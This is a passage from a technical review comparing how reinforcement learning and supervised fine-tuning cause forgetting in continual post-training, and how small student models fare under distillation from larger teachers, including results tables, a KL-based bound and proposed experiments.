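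Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, fine-tuned a 7B Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks in a row. They measured forgetting as how far accuracy on a task fell from its best level by the end of the sequence. Forgetting averaged 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and updates the model according to how far each answer's reward is from the group's average.

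According to the on-policy account, RL forgets less because the model trains on its own text. Lai and colleagues instead attribute the difference to which prompts produce an update. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so it changes nothing when every answer earns the same reward. The model therefore learns only from problems it sometimes solves. SFT pushes the model towards the example answer on every problem, including those it has already mastered and those far too hard for it.

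Chen and colleagues found that a simpler RL algorithm, which doesn't compare answers within a group, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. With rewards of 0 and 1, this algorithm still updates the model when every answer is correct, so skipping mastered problems can't be essential to limiting forgetting. But it makes no update when every answer is wrong, so skipping impossible problems might still matter.

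Before starting RL, Lai and colleagues also filtered out the problems that the model never solved, and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Removing these problems shouldn't have increased forgetting unless they helped limit it, although the filter also discarded about half of the data. A more useful test would apply the filter to SFT.

Their main comparison has two weaknesses. The SFT learning rate was ten times the RL rate, and RL learned some tasks much less well than SFT did. On questions about pathology images, for example, GRPO reached a final score of 41.3% and SFT reached 62.2%.

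### Five recent tasks in sequence

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that Lai's datasets came out two to seven years before the model. The model's pretraining data may therefore have included similar material, which would make the tasks easier to retain. They chose five tasks from 2025: medical images, finding a path through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models on these in order.

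The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks, measured just after the model learned each one and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO.

| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
| GRPO | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |

RL didn't prevent forgetting here. The 4B model's accuracy on grid navigation reached 85.9% with GSPO but ended at 43.2%. With GRPO it ended at 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. The RL models still lost about half to two-thirds as many points as the SFT models, which is consistent with the claim that RL forgets less.

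Even that comparison is imperfect, because the SFT models trained on answers without reasoning, while the RL models wrote out their reasoning. Luo and colleagues also used an RL learning rate five times as high as Lai's. The extra forgetting could come from the newer tasks, the larger updates or both.

### Closeness on the new task and on old tasks

*RL's Razor* found that drift on new-task prompts predicts forgetting, and RL's usual KL penalty limits this drift. Luo and colleagues object that forgetting happens on old-task prompts, where the penalty doesn't measure drift. A model that learns to read financial charts might change little on chart prompts but a lot on an old task such as solving mazes. Limiting drift on the new task protects an old one only if the two are similar enough for the model to treat them alike.

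They prove a bound that uses the old task directly:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B × √( H × KL / 2 )

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. KL is the average of KL(old || new) per token, measured on old-task prompts and on answers that the old model writes. The proof has three main steps:

1. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. The average reward can then differ by at most B × d.
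2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits d to √(KL/2), where KL compares whole answers.
3. The divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, which equals H times the average.

With B = 1, 100 tokens and a KL of 0.0002 per token, the loss is at most √(100 × 0.0002 / 2) = 0.10, or ten points of accuracy. With the same KL per token, this bound rises to 0.45 at 2,048 tokens, the maximum answer length in Luo's training. Keeping the bound at 0.10 for answers of that length would require a KL of about 0.00001 per token.

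The bound gives the worst case, and the actual damage may be far smaller. For example, a model that starts writing "therefore" instead of "so" drifts from its old outputs without getting any more answers wrong. The bound is also consistent with the predictor in *RL's Razor*, since drift on new and old tasks may often rise together.

Luo's results suggest that keeping the model close to its reference model on the new task gives some protection. Adding the KL penalty to GRPO reduced the 4B model's forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5, while its accuracy just after learning each task fell by only 0.7 points. The penalty reduced forgetting by a similar amount in the 2B model, but accuracy just after learning each task fell by 7 points, and final accuracy was also lower. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty fails to mitigate forgetting seems too strong for the 4B model.

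### Continual Policy Optimization

The most direct way to use the bound would be to penalise drift on old-task prompts, as replay with a KL penalty does. Luo and colleagues wanted a method that stores no old data. They begin with the Fisher approximation behind EWC, then replace the Fisher information with something cheaper, the distance each weight moved while the model learned the earlier tasks. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), adds two steps to GSPO:

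1. After each task, mark the weights in each matrix that moved the most (2.5% of them in the larger models and 10% in the 2B model). Weights marked after earlier tasks stay marked.
2. During the next task, penalise any movement of the marked weights:

total loss = RL loss + λ × average, over marked weights, of | θ_i − θ_i,previous |

The reasoning is that weights which strongly affect the model's outputs tend to get large gradients, so they move further. Luo and colleagues prove a version of this for plain gradient descent. But they trained with a form of Adam, which rescales small gradients, so the link between movement and importance is weaker in practice than in the proof.

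CPO still worked well in the larger models. Average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3% in the 4B model and from 69.2% to 67.5% in the 8B model. On 11 benchmarks of other abilities, the 4B model averaged 59.5% before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. The 2B model benefited much less. Its accuracy fell 11.5 points with CPO, from 65.3% to 53.8%, and 14.8 points with GSPO.

A variant of CPO that protected randomly chosen weights left the 4B model with a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as GSPO alone, so movement does identify useful weights. Another variant, which penalised the square of the movement as EWC does, reached only 57.4%. A squared penalty barely pulls on small movements, so many weights can each drift a little, whereas CPO's penalty pulls equally hard on small and large movements. Nobody has yet reported whether CPO's penalty would help SFT as much.

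### Forgetting within one RL run

A model can also forget during RL even when its training data never changes. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the same feature of GRPO that Lai credits with preventing forgetting. Once the model reliably solves a problem, all its answers earn the same reward, so the problem stops producing updates. Updates from other problems keep changing the weights, and nothing maintains the model's ability to solve the earlier one. The problems the model learns from therefore change during training, even though the developer draws prompts from a fixed set.

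To isolate the effect of this shift, Shen and colleagues saved the answers that earned above-average rewards during an RL run. They then used those answers for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model. One copy trained on them in their original order, and the other trained on the same answers shuffled. Results for Llama 3.2 3B on code, in percentage points, were:

| Order of answers | pass@1 | pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
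|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.2 | 71.2 | 41.8 | 12.4 |
| Shuffled | 57.0 | 77.6 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject, and to lower pass@64 in five. It also led to a higher attained gain in all six, so the models learned more during training but kept less of it. Because both copies trained by SFT on identical answers, only the order can explain the difference.

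Shen and colleagues found similar forgetting when they kept groups of entirely correct answers in the data, so the loss of problems from training doesn't fully explain it. The model also changes how it solves each problem during RL, so training on later answers may teach it methods that interfere with earlier ones.

These findings are compatible with Lai's. A prompt that produces no update can't damage other abilities, but it also doesn't help preserve the model's ability to solve that prompt. The two studies also differ because Shen's tests cover problems of the kind the model is practising, while Lai's cover tasks it has finished learning and abilities it had before fine-tuning.

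### How forgetting becomes a loss of variety

RL can learn only from answers the model samples, so a rare solution may disappear for good. Suppose the success rate on a problem falls from 5% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success in a group of eight answers then falls from 34% to 0.8%, so RL can almost never reinforce the solution. Pass@1 on that problem falls by only 4.9 points, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 6%.

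Forgetting of this kind therefore produces the fall in pass@64 that researchers often read as lost variety.

In an extreme case, Shen and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on sums in which letters stand for digits. With standard RL, the model stopped improving after about 150 steps, and the share of training problems that produced any update fell to almost zero. The final pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so sampling 64 answers instead of one solved no additional problems.

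### Replaying successful answers

Shen and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which they store correct answers during RL and keep training on them. At each step, they add the ordinary token-prediction loss on some stored answers, with a weight of 0.1. When choosing what to replay, they favour problems with low recent success rates and avoid those replayed recently. Unlike a KL penalty towards the starting model, this also protects solutions the model discovered during RL.

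The table shows results without and with replay.

| Model and subject | pass@1 | pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, code | 63.0 → 65.2 | 70.3 → 83.7 | 7.9 → 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, letter sums | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 | 0.2 → 1.7 |

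Replay raised pass@64 in all eight combinations tested and reduced unrecovered loss in seven. The exception was the letter sums, where standard RL had learned too little to forget much. Replay also reduced the attained gain in most cases. The 8B model gained 6.1 points less with replay, but it still finished ahead because it retained much more.

On mathematics, replay also kept training stable at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, where standard RL collapsed and a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent the collapse. Luo's RL runs used 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is a reason to suspect that a lower rate would have reduced the forgetting in those runs, although learning rates don't transfer exactly between models and training set-ups.

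### How much depends on the SFT learning rate

SFT may look worse than it is if researchers choose its settings only for performance on the new task. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO on classifying small photographs, at various learning rates and training lengths. High learning rates improved SFT's accuracy on the new images but caused severe forgetting elsewhere. GRPO caused little forgetting at any of the settings tested.

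The same study tested whether training on spatial reasoning caused lasting damage. It extracted the vision component of each trained model and retrained it. The component from the GRPO model then performed about as well as the original, but the one from the SFT model still performed worse, so this retraining procedure did not fully reverse the loss from SFT.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the strongest evidence that better settings can prevent forgetting in SFT. They returned to Chen's worst case, in which an 8B Llama model lost 38.5 points on old tasks after SFT on exam questions. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the exam questions with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate, but their model didn't learn enough. Smaller batches may explain the difference,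 since they give the model more updates in each pass through the data.

Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with self-distillation, the on-policy method of Shenfeld and colleagues, on a 7B Qwen model. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of new-task and old-task accuracy. The results are in percentage points.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation drop |
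|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT and self-distillation are close on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a drop of at most 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points there, compared with 7.3 for SFT. On-policy training also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps developers who can't test every old ability.

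These results weaken the claim that off-policy training must cause severe forgetting, but they are still consistent with drift causing it, because careful SFT might produce less drift. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and found no clear difference between runs that forgot a lot and runs that didn't, but they don't report the KL divergence of the outputs.

### Learning a teacher's style

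SFT can make a student model forget even when the teacher's answers are all correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways, such as "4" and "four". SFT teaches it the correct answer and the teacher's preferred wording, while RL rewards every correct wording equally.

They split each wording's score into the average for its answer and a preference for that particular wording. SFT and RL change the averages in the same direction, but only SFT teaches the preferences. Suppose that on an old question every way of saying "yes", the correct answer, scores 1.0, and every way of saying "no" scores 0.5. If a new teacher's favourite way of saying "no" gains 0.8 on this question too, it now has the highest score, 1.3, and the model answers incorrectly even though "yes" still has the higher average.

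Under certain conditions, they prove that SFT causes some forgetting in this way while RL causes none. The proof for RL assumes that the model starts with no preference between wordings and that its updates are averaged over every possible answer. Real language models have strong preferences, and RL tends to amplify them, as the earlier analysis of mode collapse showed. The result is therefore better read as explaining how SFT can cause needless damage than as guaranteeing that RL avoids it. It also suggests an easy way to reduce this damage in distillation, which is to rewrite the teacher's answers in the student's style before training.

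### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing comparisons change several things at once, including who wrote the answers, which prompts produce updates, the learning rate and whether the answers contain reasoning. A better experiment would train the same starting model on the same recent tasks with three methods:

- **RL**, with no KL penalty.
- **Ordinary SFT**, on another model's correct answers with the reasoning written out.
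- **Filtered SFT**, on the same answers, but at each stage only for problems that the current model sometimes solves.

The researchers should search equally wide ranges of learning rates and batch sizes for each method, then compare whole curves of gain against forgetting. If ordinary SFT matches RL's curve, RL's advantage came mostly from tuning. If only filtered SFT matches it, Lai's explanation is right. If RL beats both, training on the model's own text probably matters in itself.

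Repeating the experiment on older, familiar tasks and in several orders would show whether the advantage depends on the tasks. The researchers should also measure KL on both new and old prompts. If runs with equal drift on the new task show very different amounts of forgetting, Luo's objection is correct and drift on the new task is a poor guide to forgetting. They should also track pass@64 during each run, because a model can keep all its old benchmark scores while losing solutions to the problems it is being trained on.

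## Do small students fail because of size or supervision?

A small student is usually further behind its teacher than a large student is, and the teacher's text is less like what the small student would write. If the small student forgets or repeats itself, the cause could be its size, the gap to its teacher or unsuitable examples, and few experiments separate these causes.

### Easy-to-hard distillation

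Liu and Zhang, who blame both failures on small capacity, offer a remedy that changes the order of the training examples:

1. The student answers every training question. Liu and Zhang rank the examples by how closely the student's answer overlaps with the reference answer, and again by the student's loss on the reference answer. They combine the ranks r₁ and r₂ into a score, 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂), which is higher for easier examples.
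2. They split the examples into four equal groups. Distillation starts with the easiest group, and each later stage adds the next one.
3. The temperature applied to both models' probabilities in the loss rises from 1 to 2. The student first learns the teacher's top choices, then more of the alternatives.

In off-policy runs, they also phase out an ordinary token-prediction loss, which had a smaller effect.

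One study distilled a 1.5B GPT-2 model into a 0.1B one with seven objectives. Its method raised the average ROUGE-L score (overlap with reference answers) by 1.5 to 2.6 points. With OPT models, the gains were 0.5 to 2.2 points.

Liu and Zhang didn't test whether the student kept its old abilities or how varied its answers were, so their scores don't show whether the method prevents forgetting or mode collapse. They sampled answers at temperature 1, where a student that puts more probability on its most likely tokens picks fewer bad ones, so the scores could have risen even if the answers became less varied.

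The order of the examples also explains less of the gain than the temperature does. These are the GPT-2 student's scores with forward KL, averaged over the five test sets:

| Order of examples | Temperature in the loss | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | Constant | 18.1 |
| Easy to hard | Constant | 17.8 |
| Easy to hard | Falling | 17.1 |
| Hard to easy | Rising | 19.1 |
| Easy to hard | Rising | 19.7 |

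Sorting the examples gave no consistent gain without the rising temperature, but even the reverse order kept nearly two-thirds of the improvement when the temperature rose. Liu and Zhang didn't try a rising temperature on unsorted examples, which might have worked about as well. They also used only one student size per family, so their results don't show whether small students need the method more than large ones.

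### Small models as their own teachers

In self-distillation, a model with the example answer in its prompt teaches the same model without the answer. This preserved old abilities well at 7B. Koh and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters, using chemistry, a mixture of four sciences, tool use and medical questions. On the new tasks, it averaged 1.5 points below supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at 3B, but more than 11 points below at the two smaller sizes.

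The small models produced poor training data. When Koh and colleagues had them rewrite example answers in their own words, average accuracy fell to 60%, even though the correct answer was in the prompt. About 8% of the rewrites left out the reasoning. A small model trained on these rewrites can therefore fail because of bad supervision, regardless of its capacity to learn.

Koh and colleagues' remedy gives the rewriting to a slightly larger model:

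1. A larger model from the same family, here Qwen2.5-7B or 14B, receives each question with its example answer. Its instructions are to rewrite the answer in its own words, keeping the final answer and the format.
2. Software compares the final answer with the original and discards the rewrite if they differ.
3. The student trains on the remaining rewrites with SFT.

The rewriter's versions must be more probable under the student model than the original answers, and more accurate than the student's own. Larger models from the student's family met both requirements.

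The table compares this method with four others, with a 7B model as the rewriter or teacher. The first two columns show percentage scores averaged over the three student sizes. The remaining columns, calculated from the published scores, show the average drop across 14 tests of old abilities. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Training | New tasks | Old tasks | Drop, 0.5B | Drop, 1.5B | Drop, 3B |
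|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 42.8 | – | – | – |
| SFT on the original examples | 52.2 | 40.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-distillation | 44.1 | 41.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.5 | 40.3 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 47.9 | 43.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Same-family rewriting | 56.4 | 41.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Students learned the most from the rewrites but retained the most with off-policy distillation. In that method, the 7B model answers the questions without seeing the examples, and software again discards wrong answers. Those students scored 1.3 points higher on old tasks than students trained on the rewrites, perhaps partly because they learned 8.5 points less.

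The poor result for on-policy distillation is surprising, given how well on-policy training protected larger models. Koh and colleagues chose the training settings for SFT and used them for every method, which may have disadvantaged on-policy distillation. They also ran each combination only once.

The 0.5B model forgot the most under every training method, which is some of the most direct evidence that smaller students are more vulnerable. With SFT, it lost 12% of its original score on old tasks, while the 3B model lost 3%. But the method mattered at least as much as the size. The 0.5B model's drop ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 points depending on the method, a wider range than SFT produced across the three sizes.

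A stronger rewriter didn't reliably help. On tool use, 96% of Qwen3.5-27B's rewrites and 99% of Gemma-4-31B's had the right answer, compared with 84% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Qwen2.5-14B. Students scored 50.5% and 56.0% with the two stronger rewriters, and 55.7% and 60.1% with the two weaker ones. The filter removes rewrites with wrong answers, so a weaker rewriter leaves fewer training examples but doesn't make them less accurate. The students also assigned higher probability to the weaker models' wording, which is probably why they learned more from it.

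### Long reasoning and strong teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the best training examples for a large student can be the wrong choice for a small one. They fine-tuned models on solutions to up to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each model's scores on five tests. They compared long solutions from one 32B teacher with short solutions from another, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table shows the score differences, in points, for Qwen2.5 students.

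| Student | Long minus short reasoning | 72B minus 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Students with 3B parameters or fewer learned more from short reasoning than from long reasoning in a comparison where both teachers were the same size. The teacher's size made little difference to the 1.5B and 3B students. The 3B student scored 45.9% when trained on one-fifth long and four-fifths short solutions, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long solutions alone.

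Parameter count alone can't explain why small students fail. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a smaller disadvantage with long reasoning than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small general models lack the background knowledge to follow the reasoning.

The table also omits the students' performance before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added that baseline when they repeated the experiments with the published code and data in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. Most students were worse at mathematics after distillation than before it, so Li's comparisons mainly show which examples did less damage. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they found that runs with fewer updates did less harm. They also attributed the apparent success of one published remedy for the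 capacity gap largely to its use of fewer updates.

They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by an average of more than 30 points. Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one advantage of a stronger teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues instead used every correct answer from each teacher.

Distillation now helped on most tasks. In the comparison of 14B and 72B teachers, it worked on 11 tasks, and on 8 of those the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost its advantage as students grew. In the comparison of short and long reasoning, this pattern appeared on only 2 of the 10 tasks where distillation worked. When the teachers' own scores differed a lot, the stronger one produced better or comparable students.

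They conclude that the capacity gap "does not consistently dominate". That is fair for reasoning length, but 8 of 11 suggests that teacher size often matters. The evidence on individual tasks is weak, though, because the test sets were small and no such pattern persisted when they repeated four tasks with three random seeds. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also reports that student performance peaks at an intermediate teacher size, so some kind of capacity gap is probably real.

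### How many examples a small student needs

Some of the damage from training on long reasoning is temporary. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to mathematics problems. With 8,000 solutions, accuracy fell in every model family. Even a 14B model dropped from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy.

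Recovery depended on size. The 14B model was well above its original score after training on 16,000 examples, and the 1.5B Qwen model was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest models never recovered. With all 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14% before training, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

Li and colleagues used at most 7,500 examples, close to the number that did so much damage in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Li's 1.5B student may have needed more long solutions rather than shorter ones. Luo's two smallest models failed even after 220,000 examples, which is better evidence of a limit related to size. But Luo and colleagues didn't train the same models on equally large sets of short solutions, so the limit may apply only to long reasoning.

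Some researchers think small students copy the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After training on 8,000 examples, about 75% of Qwen models' answers contained passages reconsidering earlier work, up from under 5%. In the 1.5B and 3B models, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than answers without such passages.

Longer answers leave more room for mistakes. If each step is correct 99% of the time and the model doesn't fix its mistakes, a 10-step answer is right 90% of the time and a 60-step answer only 55%. On simple arithmetic, the 7B model's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens after training on 8,000 examples, while its accuracy fell by 30%. This would look like forgetting in a before-and-after test, but the model may still be able to do each calculation.

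### Loops in distilled reasoning models

Researchers have directly measured one failure, repetition within an answer, in both students and their teachers. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME competition problems in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The table shows results at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable token.

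| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

Smaller models looped more within each family, and the OpenThinker3 student looped far more than its teacher. But the gap between the two 1.5B students was 46 points, larger than the 39-point gap between the small and large R1 students. The two 32B models also differed greatly. Training evidently matters as well as size, although the models in each same-size pair may have had different starting points. Several ordinary chat models, including a 1.5B one, hardly looped at all.

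Since a perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher, Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and goes back over earlier work with probability p. Going back is easy to learn. If the student can't tell the correct step from n − 1 wrong ones, the best it can do under ordinary token prediction is:

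probability of each possible next step = (1 − p)/n

probability of going back = p

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives each next step a probability of 0.14 and going back a probability of 0.30. At temperature 0, it therefore always goes back, even though the teacher always moves forward.

The researchers reproduced this looping in a small transformer trained to find paths through graphs. The network had enough capacity for the task but didn't learn the solution during training. At temperature 0, it looped heavily and reached its goal only 5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the paths. Shortening the paths made the task easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared. In another test, too little capacity also caused looping, so small size is one of several possible causes.

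Loops also appeared when the teacher chose evenly among the paths and there was no difficult step to learn. The network slightly preferred some paths, and its top choice stayed the same on about 80% of consecutive visits to a junction, so it kept retrying the same wrong paths. Accuracy was 44% at temperature 0 and about 99% at higher temperatures. Training on examples that slightly favoured untried paths eliminated the loops at temperature 0 and raised accuracy to 100%.

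A higher sampling temperature reduces looping but does not correct what the student learned. In one version of the harder graph task, the network's answers at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer answers than their teacher at temperatures where loops were rare. Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to the teacher's solutions at the steps a student finds hardest.

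### What students don't inherit

Students also fail to learn some things their teachers know, such as memorised text. This isn't forgetting, because the student never had the knowledge. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12B Pythia model on a million web passages. They trained two copies of a 1.4B model on the same passages, one with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with forward-KL distillation from the 12B model. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly.

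The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the fine-tuned small model 0.17% and the distilled student 0.07%. The two small models were the same size, so the difference between them must come from their training. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher memorised but the fine-tuned small model didn't, the student memorised only 18.

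Borkar and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning forces a model to give a high probability to the exact next token even when it is uncertain, while distillation lets it remain uncertain. But when the teacher is nearly certain of the next token, forward KL trains the student toward almost the same target as token prediction. Their distillation loss uses a temperature of 2, which softens the teacher's probabilities and may therefore explain part of the effect. They found that higher temperatures reduced memorisation.

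Another student trained on text the teacher generated when prompted with the first 50 tokens of each passage. It also memorised 0.07% of the original passages, which is unsurprising because its training text rarely included their real endings. But it inherited 50 of the passages only the teacher had memorised, nearly three times as many as the first student. Distillation from text alone is therefore riskier if the teacher's training data is private.

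### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of a student's size from the effect of how far it lags behind its teacher. When several students share a teacher, the smallest is usually also the furthest behind. Training the same student with different teachers changes the gap, but it also changes the style of the examples.

Intermediate checkpoints could help separate the effects of size and supervision. Researchers could compare a finished 1.5B model with a partly pretrained 3B model from the same family that has the same average score. Both would be equally far behind a given teacher, but the 3B model would have twice as many parameters and probably more unused capacity. Researchers could train both on the teacher's original answers, and again on versions rewritten so that both students find them equally probable, then compare forgetting at equal gains on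 the new task.

If the 1.5B model forgot more than the larger model even with the rewritten answers, its limited capacity would be the likely cause. If both forgot equally but a stronger teacher made both worse, the gap between teacher and student would matter more than size. If rewriting the answers removed most of the damage in both models, changing the examples would be a better first step than choosing a larger student.

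The same experiment should measure how much correct answers vary in the teacher, and in each student before and after distillation. None of the studies in this section measured this. The looping results show that small reasoning students often repeat themselves within an answer, but not that they give the same answer each time.
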